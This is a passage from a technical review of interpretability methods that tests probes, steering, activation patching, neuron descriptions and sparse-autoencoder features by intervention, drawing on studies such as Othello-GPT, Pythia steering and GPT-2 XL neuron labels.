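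The two studies therefore differ mainly on what can be concluded when removing information doesn't change a network's predictions, and less on how networks handle brackets. Sharma's result supports the claim that certain directions in the final activation don't affect the choice of closing bracket. Showing that the network doesn't use depth would require erasing depth before the second layer's attention, confirming with a refitted probe that it is gone, and also measuring predictions at the depth limits.

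## Steering and swapping along the direction a probe reads

Researchers can also change a variable's value in an activation instead of deleting it. If a probe reads "singular", they push the activation until the probe reads "plural", or copy in an activation from a sentence with a plural subject, and check whether the verb changes too. This tests a more specific prediction than deletion does, because almost any damage can make a network worse at its task, but damage rarely produces a plural verb in particular. If the verb doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the push may have been too small, in the wrong layer or in a poorly chosen direction.

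### Board positions in Othello-GPT

The clearest success comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and every move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Its training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3", with no board or rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time.

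Nonlinear probes could read the state of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a disc of the other colour. They repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth to the last. They then compared the network's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves missed.

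The edit reduced the average number of errors in the predictions, judged by the legal moves on the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Comparing against no edit is normally a weak control, but this matters less here because a random edit is very unlikely to produce the exact list of legal moves for a board that the researchers chose in advance.

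Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had performed poorly because of their labels. Those probes classified discs as black or white, and their error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% for a network with random weights. When the probes instead classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, linear accuracy rose from about 75% to over 99%. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour is then the product $mt$, which no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can equal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) has since shown that disc placement alone accounts for the accuracy of the linear black/white probe, but not for that of the mine/yours probe.

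With the right labels, one vector addition per layer was enough to edit the board. Flipping a disc left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

Both groups had to edit several layers. When Li and colleagues made a single edit, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, but the new colour eventually persisted after repeated edits. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing one layer still had some effect in the original experiment, and argues that one layer may be enough to read a board, while controlling it takes several.

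Later work also found limits. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game, and shallow networks made less causal use of the board. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a network can do well without knowing the whole position. Nanda and colleagues found that the network often settled on the legal moves before the full board was readable, but their edits after move 30 still worked, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. The board can therefore affect the output even when the network seems to have an easier way to find the moves.

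### Steering Pythia during training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) found almost no such control in ordinary language models. The study covers six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints (copies saved during training) between step 1,000 and step 143,000. It uses four families of tasks. One contrasts two answer formats, and the others add distracting cues, a learned expectation that favours the wrong answer, or interference from related but incorrect patterns.

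For each of the 192 combinations, Xun trained a logistic probe at the place where the variable was easiest to read. From step 1,000 onwards, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) Xun then steered with a vector of length 1 in the probe's direction and measured the change in the answer margin, which is the correct token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. As a control, Xun steered with random vectors of the same length at the same place. The result for each model and checkpoint is a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the probe direction's effect and the average random effect.

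In 43 of the 48 cells, the z-score was between −2 and 2. Steering made the answer significantly worse in four cells and better in one, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000 (z = 2.49). One success is about what chance would produce, since roughly one in 44 useless directions would score above 2. The improvement was also gone by the next checkpoint. None of the six fully trained models passes.

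The harmful results seem less likely to be due to chance. All four come from the first 2,000 steps, where all 12 cells have negative scores, while 21 of the 36 later cells have positive scores. Xun can't explain the early harm, but it may be weak evidence about steering a working model, because these models could barely do the tasks yet. At step 1,000, the largest model's own answer margin separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.52. The late failures are more informative. By the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.97, so the model had plenty of behaviour to steer, but the z-score was still −0.56.

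Xun fixed the thresholds and controls before collecting the results, and planned a replication on another model family, OLMo-2. The replication showed the same pattern, with smaller magnitudes. Probes were accurate from the earliest checkpoint, and steering did no better than random. Xun classes the replication as "weak" because it had two model sizes, and the rules required that label for any replication with fewer than three.

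### The size of the push

A push of length 1 may be too weak to test anything. Xun measured the usual size of the activation's component along the probe direction. In the largest model, this size grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, so the same push went from 26 times the component's usual size to less than half of it.

Xun replies that the null cells stayed flat at every strength tested, but the paper doesn't list the strengths, so readers can't tell how far the curves extend. Xun also divides each effect by the component's usual size and gets at most 0.11% in the three largest models at the end of training. Xun concludes from this that the network uses the direction less and less. But the push stayed at length 1 while the component grew up to 57-fold, so the ratio would have shrunk even if the push's effect had stayed the same.

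The comparison with random directions is better evidence. For small pushes, the change in a logit is roughly proportional to the size of the push for both probe and random directions, so doubling the push leaves the z-score about the same. A larger push would therefore distinguish the probe directions from random ones only if the response were nonlinear, for example if a later neuron switched on past some threshold. The largest effect in any cell was 0.016 logits, while a typical random push moved the 12-billion-parameter model's margin by 0.033. Xun's result is thus fairly convincing for small pushes but does not settle whether large ones would work.

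Large pushes along a probe's direction worked in a study of story writing. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 500 stories each and trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next. For "social" events, which change the relations between characters, the probes reached an average precision of 0.68 on OLMo-3.1-32B and 0.67 on Gemma-4-31B, compared with 0.37 and 0.28 for a constant guess. They then added the probe's direction at one layer for every token the model wrote. They measured the size of each push in standard deviations of the activation's normal variation along that direction. One standard deviation was 1.69 in OLMo and 0.045 in Gemma.

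The table gives the pilot results, with 30 stories per condition. The first percentage in each pair is the change in the share of social events when steering towards them, and the second is the change when steering away.

| Dose (standard deviations) | OLMo: length of push | OLMo: change in social events | Gemma: length of push | Gemma: change in social events | Gemma: degenerate stories out of 30 |
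|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | +0.6 / −3.3 | 0.05 | −1.1 / −1.5 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 3.4 | +0.5 / −0.9 | 0.09 | +2.8 / −0.4 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | 6.8 | +12.3 / −4.8 | 0.18 | +0.5 / +1.6 | 0 / 0 |
| 8 | 13.5 | +8.2 / −9.4 | 0.36 | −11.7 / −13.9 | 22 / 29 |
| 16 | 27.0 | +12.8 / −26.3 | 0.72 | −23.7 / −23.7 | 30 / 30 |
| 32 | 54.0 | +31.1 / −32.6 | 1.44 | −26.5 / −26.5 | 30 / 30 |

Jung and colleagues found that steering OLMo along the probe direction had no effect at doses up to 2 standard deviations, but at 16 and 32 it could raise or lower the share of social events in the model's stories. With 100 stories per condition, a dose of 16 raised the share by 17 percentage points or lowered it by 24, and both effects were larger than that of a random push of the same size. At 32, pushing towards social events also left 7 of the 100 stories with no events at all.

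These stories are a noisier measure than Xun's logits, so a weak push may have had a small effect that 30 stories were too few to show. A weak push can therefore still produce a false null. The table also shows why a length of 1 means little without knowing the model, since a push of 1.7 had no visible effect in OLMo, while a push of 0.72 destroyed every story in Gemma.

Pushing Gemma along its probe direction had a far larger effect than random pushes of the same size, which left its stories intact. But pushing either way along the probe direction produced text with no events in it, and no strength between no effect and collapse gave the predicted change. The finding doesn't survive by the definition used here, though it would if any change in output counted.

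### Probes with equal accuracy and unequal effects

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes with different directions can predict a concept equally well, so accuracy alone can't show which of these directions the network uses, if any.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in the activations of LLaMA-2 models. They then pushed activations along each probe's direction to test whether this changed how the model labeled a statement, true or false. They fitted the direction in three ways. *Mass-mean* probing uses the difference between the two groups' average activations, as mean projection does. Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the two groups, and contrast-consistent search finds one without using labels. All three had very similar accuracy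 on statements about Spanish–English translations, but mass-mean directions steered the model best in 7 of 8 experimental conditions, often by a wide margin.

A small example suggests why. Suppose true and false statements differ by (1, 0) on average, and that the two numbers in the activation also vary together for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. The mean difference points along (1, 0). For bell-shaped groups like these, logistic regression points along

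$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}) \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The classifier uses the second number to cancel noise in the first, which is good for reading. But a push of length 1 along its direction moves the first number by only 0.74 and the second by −0.67, although truth has no effect on the second number. If later layers use that number for something else, the push disturbs it. Mean projection did less collateral damage than repeated classifiers in the deletion experiments too.

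In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, directions fitted to likely and unlikely text, regardless of truth, were poor at classifying statements as true or false but surprisingly effective for steering. This may be because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the translation statements. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data helped in some cases, but mass-mean directions from that mixture did poorly in the 70-billion-parameter model. Because all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, the experiments can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

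A direction can also have a large effect under intervention but work poorly as a probe. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports an axis in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, whose effect under intervention was 38 standard deviations above that of random directions. As a probe for which of two tasks the model was doing, the same axis scored 54%, while random directions averaged 82.5%. The axis may carry information about something other than the task, but a researcher who ranked directions by how well they identified the task would have discarded it.

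Successful steering doesn't show that a direction is the only one that would work. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello variants and found that a probe for the classic game could edit boards in another variant nearly as well as that variant's own probe, although the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

### Four methods compared by intervention

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared probes with three other ways of finding a direction, which were the logit lens, the tuned lens and sparse autoencoders. The *logit lens* applies the network's output matrix directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers, to score every token in the vocabulary. The *tuned lens* adds a learned correction. To steer with a lens, the researchers raised the score for a word such as "yoga" and worked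 backwards to an activation that would give that score.

The experiments covered ten topics on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, using 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". Steering counted as successful if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. Every probe had classified its topic with 100% accuracy on both training and test data, yet probes and SAE features needed much larger edits than the logit lens and tuned lens to reach a reasonable success rate. When the text stayed about as coherent as usual, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%, and none of the original methods did better. Asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any of them.

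Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes learned accidental regularities in their training data, which consisted of 200 pairs of sentences. The success criterion also favoured the lenses, because a lens direction raises the score of a particular word and success meant that the word appeared. The researchers couldn't set up the logit lens for French, and no method worked consistently across French, religious language and gendered language.

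The models in this comparison are now old and small, but its main result has held up. AxBench (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, independently reached similar conclusions. It also introduced a method that trains directions for steering and did better than the logit lens on Gemma 2 2B. Bhalla and colleagues added the method to a later version of their paper.

### Swapping whole activations

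Patching an entire activation doesn't require the researcher to choose a direction or steering strength, though they still have to choose where to patch. The patched activation comes from a real input, so its size is one the network normally produces. This makes a failure harder to attribute to the size of the intervention.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used this method to check a claim that language models plan their stories. Dong and colleagues (2025) had found that probes on the end of a prompt could predict which animal a model would later introduce, and took this as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the probing with a prompt that asks for one more sentence containing a new animal. For the four most common animals, the probes had F1 scores (which balance missed cases against false alarms) of 0.6 to 0.7 on Llama 3 8B in all but the first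 layer, about 0.6 on Qwen3 8B and 32B, and below 0.5 on the other Qwen3 models.

They then took two prompts that had led to different animals and copied the last token's activations from one to the other in every layer at once. If those activations determined the animal, the model should switch to the other prompt's animal. Each of the six models tested did so less than 10% of the time, and in more than 70% of cases the animal didn't change. Llama 3 8B, the only one of Dong's models in the test, responded more than the rest.

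Some of the switches may be due to chance. If disturbing the model made it produce one of the other three common animals at random, and the animal changed in 30% of stories, it would match the intended one in 10% of all stories.

This result counts against the claim that the final token of the prompt holds a plan for the animal. Earlier tokens could still hold one, because they kept their original activations and the model could attend to them while writing. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the task needs planning at all, because phrases like "a small, curious" fit almost any animal.

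One study found evidence of planning that survived a causal test. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". Switching off internal features for the upcoming word made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and amplifying them fivefold made "an" more likely where it had been wrong. Amplifying random features didn't help. The effect was close to zero when the correct article was "a", which the models choose by default.

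The effect of an activation patch can depend more on where it is applied than on how well a probe can read the variable there. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, and it learned to do so perfectly. A vision transformer cuts an image into pieces, treats each one as a token, and adds a *CLS token* that collects information for the final answer. Huang and Chang made pairs of images that differed by one or more objects, copied activations between them, and trained probes to read the total count from individual tokens.

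In the middle layers, probes could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token didn't change the answer until the final layers. Probes could read little about the count from the object tokens' middle-layer activations, yet copying one of these activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the same object was in both images. By the final layers, probes could read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer.

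The late failure follows largely from the network's architecture. The output depends only on the CLS token, so information in an object token can't matter once no attention layer is left to move it. In one pair, the clean image had four objects and the corrupted image had one. Patching the shared rectangle in the middle layers raised the answer to 2, and patching a square as well raised it to 3, but no combination of the rectangle and two squares gave 4. Each object token seems to carry a partial signal that later layers combine. A probe that reads the total from a single token would mostly miss this. Huang and Chang call their account of the mechanism preliminary. They report that these patterns generally hold across 20 image pairs from one trained network, but give no success rate.

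### What separates the passes from the failures

The evidence is strongest that the choice of direction matters, because Marks and Tegmark changed only the fitting method and got different results from probes of similar accuracy. The best evidence that intervention strength matters comes from OLMo, where the same direction in the same layer failed at 2 standard deviations and worked at 16. The evidence from the counting network that the choice of layer matters is equally direct.

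Xun made the riskier choice in all three respects, using directions from logistic regression, a fixed push whose relative size varied enormously between checkpoints, and a single site chosen because the probe was most accurate there. In the counting network, choosing object-token layers by probe accuracy would have selected exactly the layers where patching has no effect. Jung and colleagues also chose their layer by probe accuracy, with one success and one failure. The 43 null cells are therefore good evidence against assuming that an accurate probe gives a usable steering direction, but much weaker evidence that Pythia doesn't use the variables.

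How close a variable is to the output also seems to matter, but no study here varied only that. The board in Othello-GPT determines which moves are legal at the next step, and a lens direction corresponds to an output word. The animal in the story comes several words later, and swapping one token's activations rarely changed it. Steering failed on Xun's variables even though they concerned the next token, so closeness isn't enough. Social events unfold over whole paragraphs, yet applying OLMo's direction at every token changed how often they occurred, so closeness isn't always necessary either.

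## Neuron descriptions and sparse autoencoder features under intervention

With a probe, researchers start from a concept and search for a direction. They also work in reverse, starting from a unit, such as a neuron or an SAE feature, and labeling it based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. This method scales well because a language model can write the labels. But a label like "days of the week" only describes what activates the unit. Researchers have to intervene on the unit to find out whether it also affects what the network does with days of the week.

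### Selective units in image networks

Early tests of this kind used image classifiers, in which some units respond mostly to one class of image. It seemed natural to assume that such units matter for recognising that class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. They defined a unit's selectivity as

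$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose. They used zeros because replacing units with their averages did more damage in their networks. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. They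 suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying them could be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran similar ablations but also measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy barely reflects such losses, because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

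Ablating single units in that network's last convolutional layer showed that more than half of them lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. This rate needs a control, since almost any disturbance will look harmful if judged by the worst affected of 365 classes. Zhou and colleagues therefore randomly rotated the layer's activations and ablated the resulting directions, which reduced accuracy on individual classes less than ablating real units did.

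Zhou and colleagues also found that ablating more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but the two papers differ on what selectivity should predict. If a unit responds to beds, one would expect ablating it to make the network worse at scenes with beds, and selectivity was a good guide to damage to particular classes. It was less good at identifying which class would suffer most. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on three networks to predict this from a unit's selectivity for each class. On two other networks, the classifier was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing, so selectivity is informative but the prediction still fails for most units.

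Neither paper can show whether networks need selective units at all. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation only tests a trained network, which may have learned to depend on units it could have done without. It also describes a study in which removing many units at once suggested that selectivity helps, although removing them one at a time had not, possibly because other units make up for the loss of one.

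### Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons

In 2023, Bills and co-workers used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited a sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8.

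The first test checked whether the descriptions matched what activates the neurons, using sentences with words that fit the description and sentences with words that activated the neuron. On average, neurons activated on 64% of the inputs their descriptions covered (precision 0.64), and the descriptions covered only half of the inputs that activated the neurons (recall 0.50). For example, a "days of the week" neuron failed to activate on a sentence about Thursday but activated on one about Philadelphia.

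Descriptions with scores above 0.8 could be this inaccurate because GPT-4 scored each one on only ten text excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts will reveal the error.

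The causal test was a form of activation patching. Huang and colleagues explain it with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Their tasks were naming a country's capital, putting a verb into the right tense, converting units and comparing numbers.

They expected single neurons to have little effect, so they patched groups of neurons with activations from another prompt. For each concept, such as numbers or locations, they ranked a layer's MLP neurons in three ways: by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept, by how well activation correlated with the concept's tokens, and at random. They then patched increasing shares of each ranking, from the top 1% to the whole layer, and counted how often the model gave the other prompt's answer.

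On most tasks, neurons ranked by description did about as well as random ones. The exception was numbers, where the description ranking beat random but did much worse than the token ranking. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons by token correlation produced 80% of the effect of swapping them all.

The token ranking is also correlational, so the failure of the descriptions doesn't show that a neuron's activations are uninformative about its effects. Much of the useful information seems to be lost when GPT-4 reduces a few excerpts to a short phrase.

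The comparison favours the token ranking, which used the tokens in the test inputs, while GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from general text. The test can also miss neurons that fit their labels. A neuron that responded equally to every number would fit the label "numbers" perfectly, but swapping its value between two numbers would change nothing. The same limitation applies to the neurons from the token ranking, which were also chosen only for responding to the concept's tokens and not to others, yet swapping them did change the answers.

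Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. Even the successful swap, of 20% of the first layer, involved 1,280 neurons. Their study therefore supports a claim about large groups of neurons, although the labels described individual neurons.

### Features that respond and features that act

SAE features are supposed to be easier to label than neurons because each should stand for one concept. Most labels still come from the examples that activate a feature most strongly. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these labels also describe a feature's effect on the output. They amplified a feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other features chosen at random. They then gave a second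 language model the label and the three sets of texts, and it had to pick the set produced by amplifying the labeled feature.

For features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, labels based on activating examples led the judge to the right choice 49.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. If the judge guessed whenever a label didn't help, the labels helped for about 24% of features, since 0.24 + 0.76 / 3 ≈ 0.49.

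Labels written from the tokens whose logits changed most under amplification did better, at 54.9%. Labels written by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction scored 56.5%, or about 35% of features on the same assumption. The logit lens requires no intervention, so a correlational method predicted the effects of intervening about as well as an interventional one. Combining kinds of label worked best.

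A feature's inputs can be a poor guide to its effects. One of their example features activates on text about competition in business and finance but promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". In a sample of 100 features whose input and output labels had both passed testing, the two labels were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, one label was more general than the other or the two described complementary aspects. Agreement is probably lower among features in general, since this sample excluded features with a label that failed.

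Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed scores for telling the two roles apart. For each feature, they use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens it should promote most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. To get the *output score*, they strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure the increase in

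$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the listed token that the model ranks highest, $r$ is that token's rank, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features in any layer scored high on both. One feature in layer 8, which activates on words like "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

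About 60% of features had output scores below 0.01, so roughly 40% passed this very low threshold. Discarding the features that fell below it made steering noticeably more successful, while discarding the same number at random did not. Some of that gain comes from how success was measured, because the output score and the success rate in this experiment both depend on the same 20 tokens.

AxBench gives a more independent check because a language model judges the steered text, on a scale from 0 to 2. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.1, the average rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. These are increases by factors of 1.9 and 1.2 over their own unfiltered runs. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. Simply prompting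 the model for the concept scored about 1.07.

Other studies have found a weak connection between labels and effects. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each on how well labels predicted its features' activations and how well its features steered the model. Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the better labels also steered better about 65% of the time. When they kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation disappeared. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks, that the features most correlated with a behaviour were not the best for steering it.

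The connection between what activates a feature and what the feature does was closer in a self-driving system. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited road images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed most. Features that became more active after these edits also tended to increase braking when the researchers amplified them. Perhaps the connection was closer because almost everything a driving model detects is relevant to its few outputs, while a language model can detect the word "primary" without becoming more likely to produce it.

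### Single features and sets of features

Single-feature tests can also miss real effects. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that an SAE may split one concept across several features, so ablating one leaves the others to carry the information. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found such an effect in Qwen3-1.7B with three features associated with philosophical language. The model could still write recipes and instructions for changing a tyre when they suppressed any one of the features, but when they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 texts contained obvious placeholders in place of content. Random directions that distorted the activations equally produced such placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 texts.

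They also found a feature whose effect depended on how strongly it was amplified. Its top examples were disclaimers about being an AI, which the model normally included in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strong amplification reduced this to 0%. At a medium strength, some answers took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. A researcher who expected more disclaimers would have rejected the label, although the feature clearly affects them. A planned search through 50 features found no other coherent case, so such reversals may be unusual, but many of the texts in that search had already degenerated.

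A feature's effect can also vary with the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, picked features that were regularly active when Gemma-2 2B answered correctly. They picked one set for each combination of three SAEs and four tasks, which included translating and copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The 12 sets contained 4 to 78 features each. Most features were specific to one task, though a few recurred in several.

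Hoang and colleagues then removed individual features in many different contexts and compared how the logits changed. Few features had a consistent effect. This makes sense for a copying feature, because the word it should promote changes with the prompt. Such a feature would get a low output score from Arad's method, which is based on a fixed list of words, even if the model relied on it heavily. The 60% of features with low output scores may therefore include many that the model relies on.

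### Supposed reasoning features

Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, suspected that many of these features just respond to words common in such solutions, like "wait" or "let". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two kinds of text.

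For each feature, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most into ordinary web text. This raised the feature's activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations in 45% to 90% of cases, depending on the combination. In the 14 main combinations, it raised activation by at least 0.8 standard deviations in 23% to 66% of cases. Both ranges are somewhat inflated because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting tokens and kept the strongest result.

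Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, searched for counterexamples for 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. For each feature, it had up to ten rounds to write ordinary text that activated the feature and to paraphrase reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. None of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature by the study's criteria.

This standard is demanding because the feature has to pass a search designed to make it fail. It would help to know how a feature with an uncontroversial label, such as French text, does on the same test. The result also isn't a survival rate in the sense used here, because inserting tokens into the input shows what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the output. A feature that responds to "wait" could still cause the model to go back and check its work.

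Ma and colleagues suggest that the way SAEs are trained may make them favour such cues. One common method penalises the total size of the feature activations, which in a simple case shrinks every component by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. Suppose a reasoning activation has a cue of size 1 along one direction and equally strong variation spread across 100 others, so that a typical component there is 0.1. If the penalty shrinks each component by 0.2, the cue still has a size of 0.8, while the spread-out variation loses about 99% of its squared size. The remaining features will then mostly track the cue, even if the network uses both. The example assumes that reasoning is spread out in this way, which the experiments don't establish.

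The only direct evidence about outputs comes from a small steering experiment on Gemma-3-12B. Ma and colleagues amplified the top three features one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Feature amplified | Change on AIME, from 26.7% (points) | Change on GPQA, from 37.9% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1053 | −6.7 | −24.3 |
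| 0 | −16.7 | −17.7 |
| 578 | 0 | −4.6 |

Five of the six scores fell, two of them by more than 17 points, and the sixth was unchanged. These features can clearly affect the output, but without random directions for comparison, the drops may only reflect general damage to the model.

### A truth probe split into features

The earlier example of selection came from *Decodability is Not Causality*. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively and used a probe that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE once by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe's, and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature.

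The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would predict just 0.6, and the overlap was between 11% and 14% at every size tested. Ablating 54 features that ranked highly in both flipped the model's answer on 27% of statements, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so garbled output didn't cause the flips.

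The 27% figure rose to 31% with 96 features removed and fell to 10% with 126, because some of the lower-ranked features had the opposite effect on the answer. The following results compare sets of 16 features.

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by activity and alignment with the probe | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
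| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The gradient ranking favors the shared features because it measures the sensitivity of the same preference that determines whether an answer flips, so some of their lead over the probe-only features is expected. But a high gradient alone isn't enough to flip many answers. The features with the highest gradients flipped only 5.4%. Ablating a feature that is already inactive changes nothing, however large its gradient. The lead was also smaller when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, where the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%.

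Inactivity also weakens the random control, because most SAE features are inactive on any given input and removing 16 random ones barely disturbs the network. Comparing the shared and probe-aligned sets is more informative. Removing the probe-aligned features took away more than twice as much of the activation's length as removing the shared features, but flipped half as many answers.

The paper's title overstates its results. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour, and the features most aligned with it had more effect than random ones. But alignment alone did not identify the features that matter most. The ablations also did not make the model more truthful. In one test with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

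These results all come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one task. In that setting, removing the best set of 16 features had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction. The researchers chose that set without gradients or interventions, by combining how closely each feature aligned with the direction and how active it was. As with the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a correlational method did well when it used the full record of activations.

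## Attention patterns, similarity scores and gradient attributions checked by intervention

Labels for neurons and SAE features describe what makes a unit respond. Researchers use other correlational methods to try to locate the parts of a network that produce an output. Attention weights show which positions a model reads from, similarity scores show which layers' activations change when the prompt changes, and gradients show how sensitive the output is to an activation. Each method ranks words, heads or layers, so researchers can test it by checking whether intervening on the highest-ranked ones affects the output more than intervening on others.

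### Attention weights as explanations

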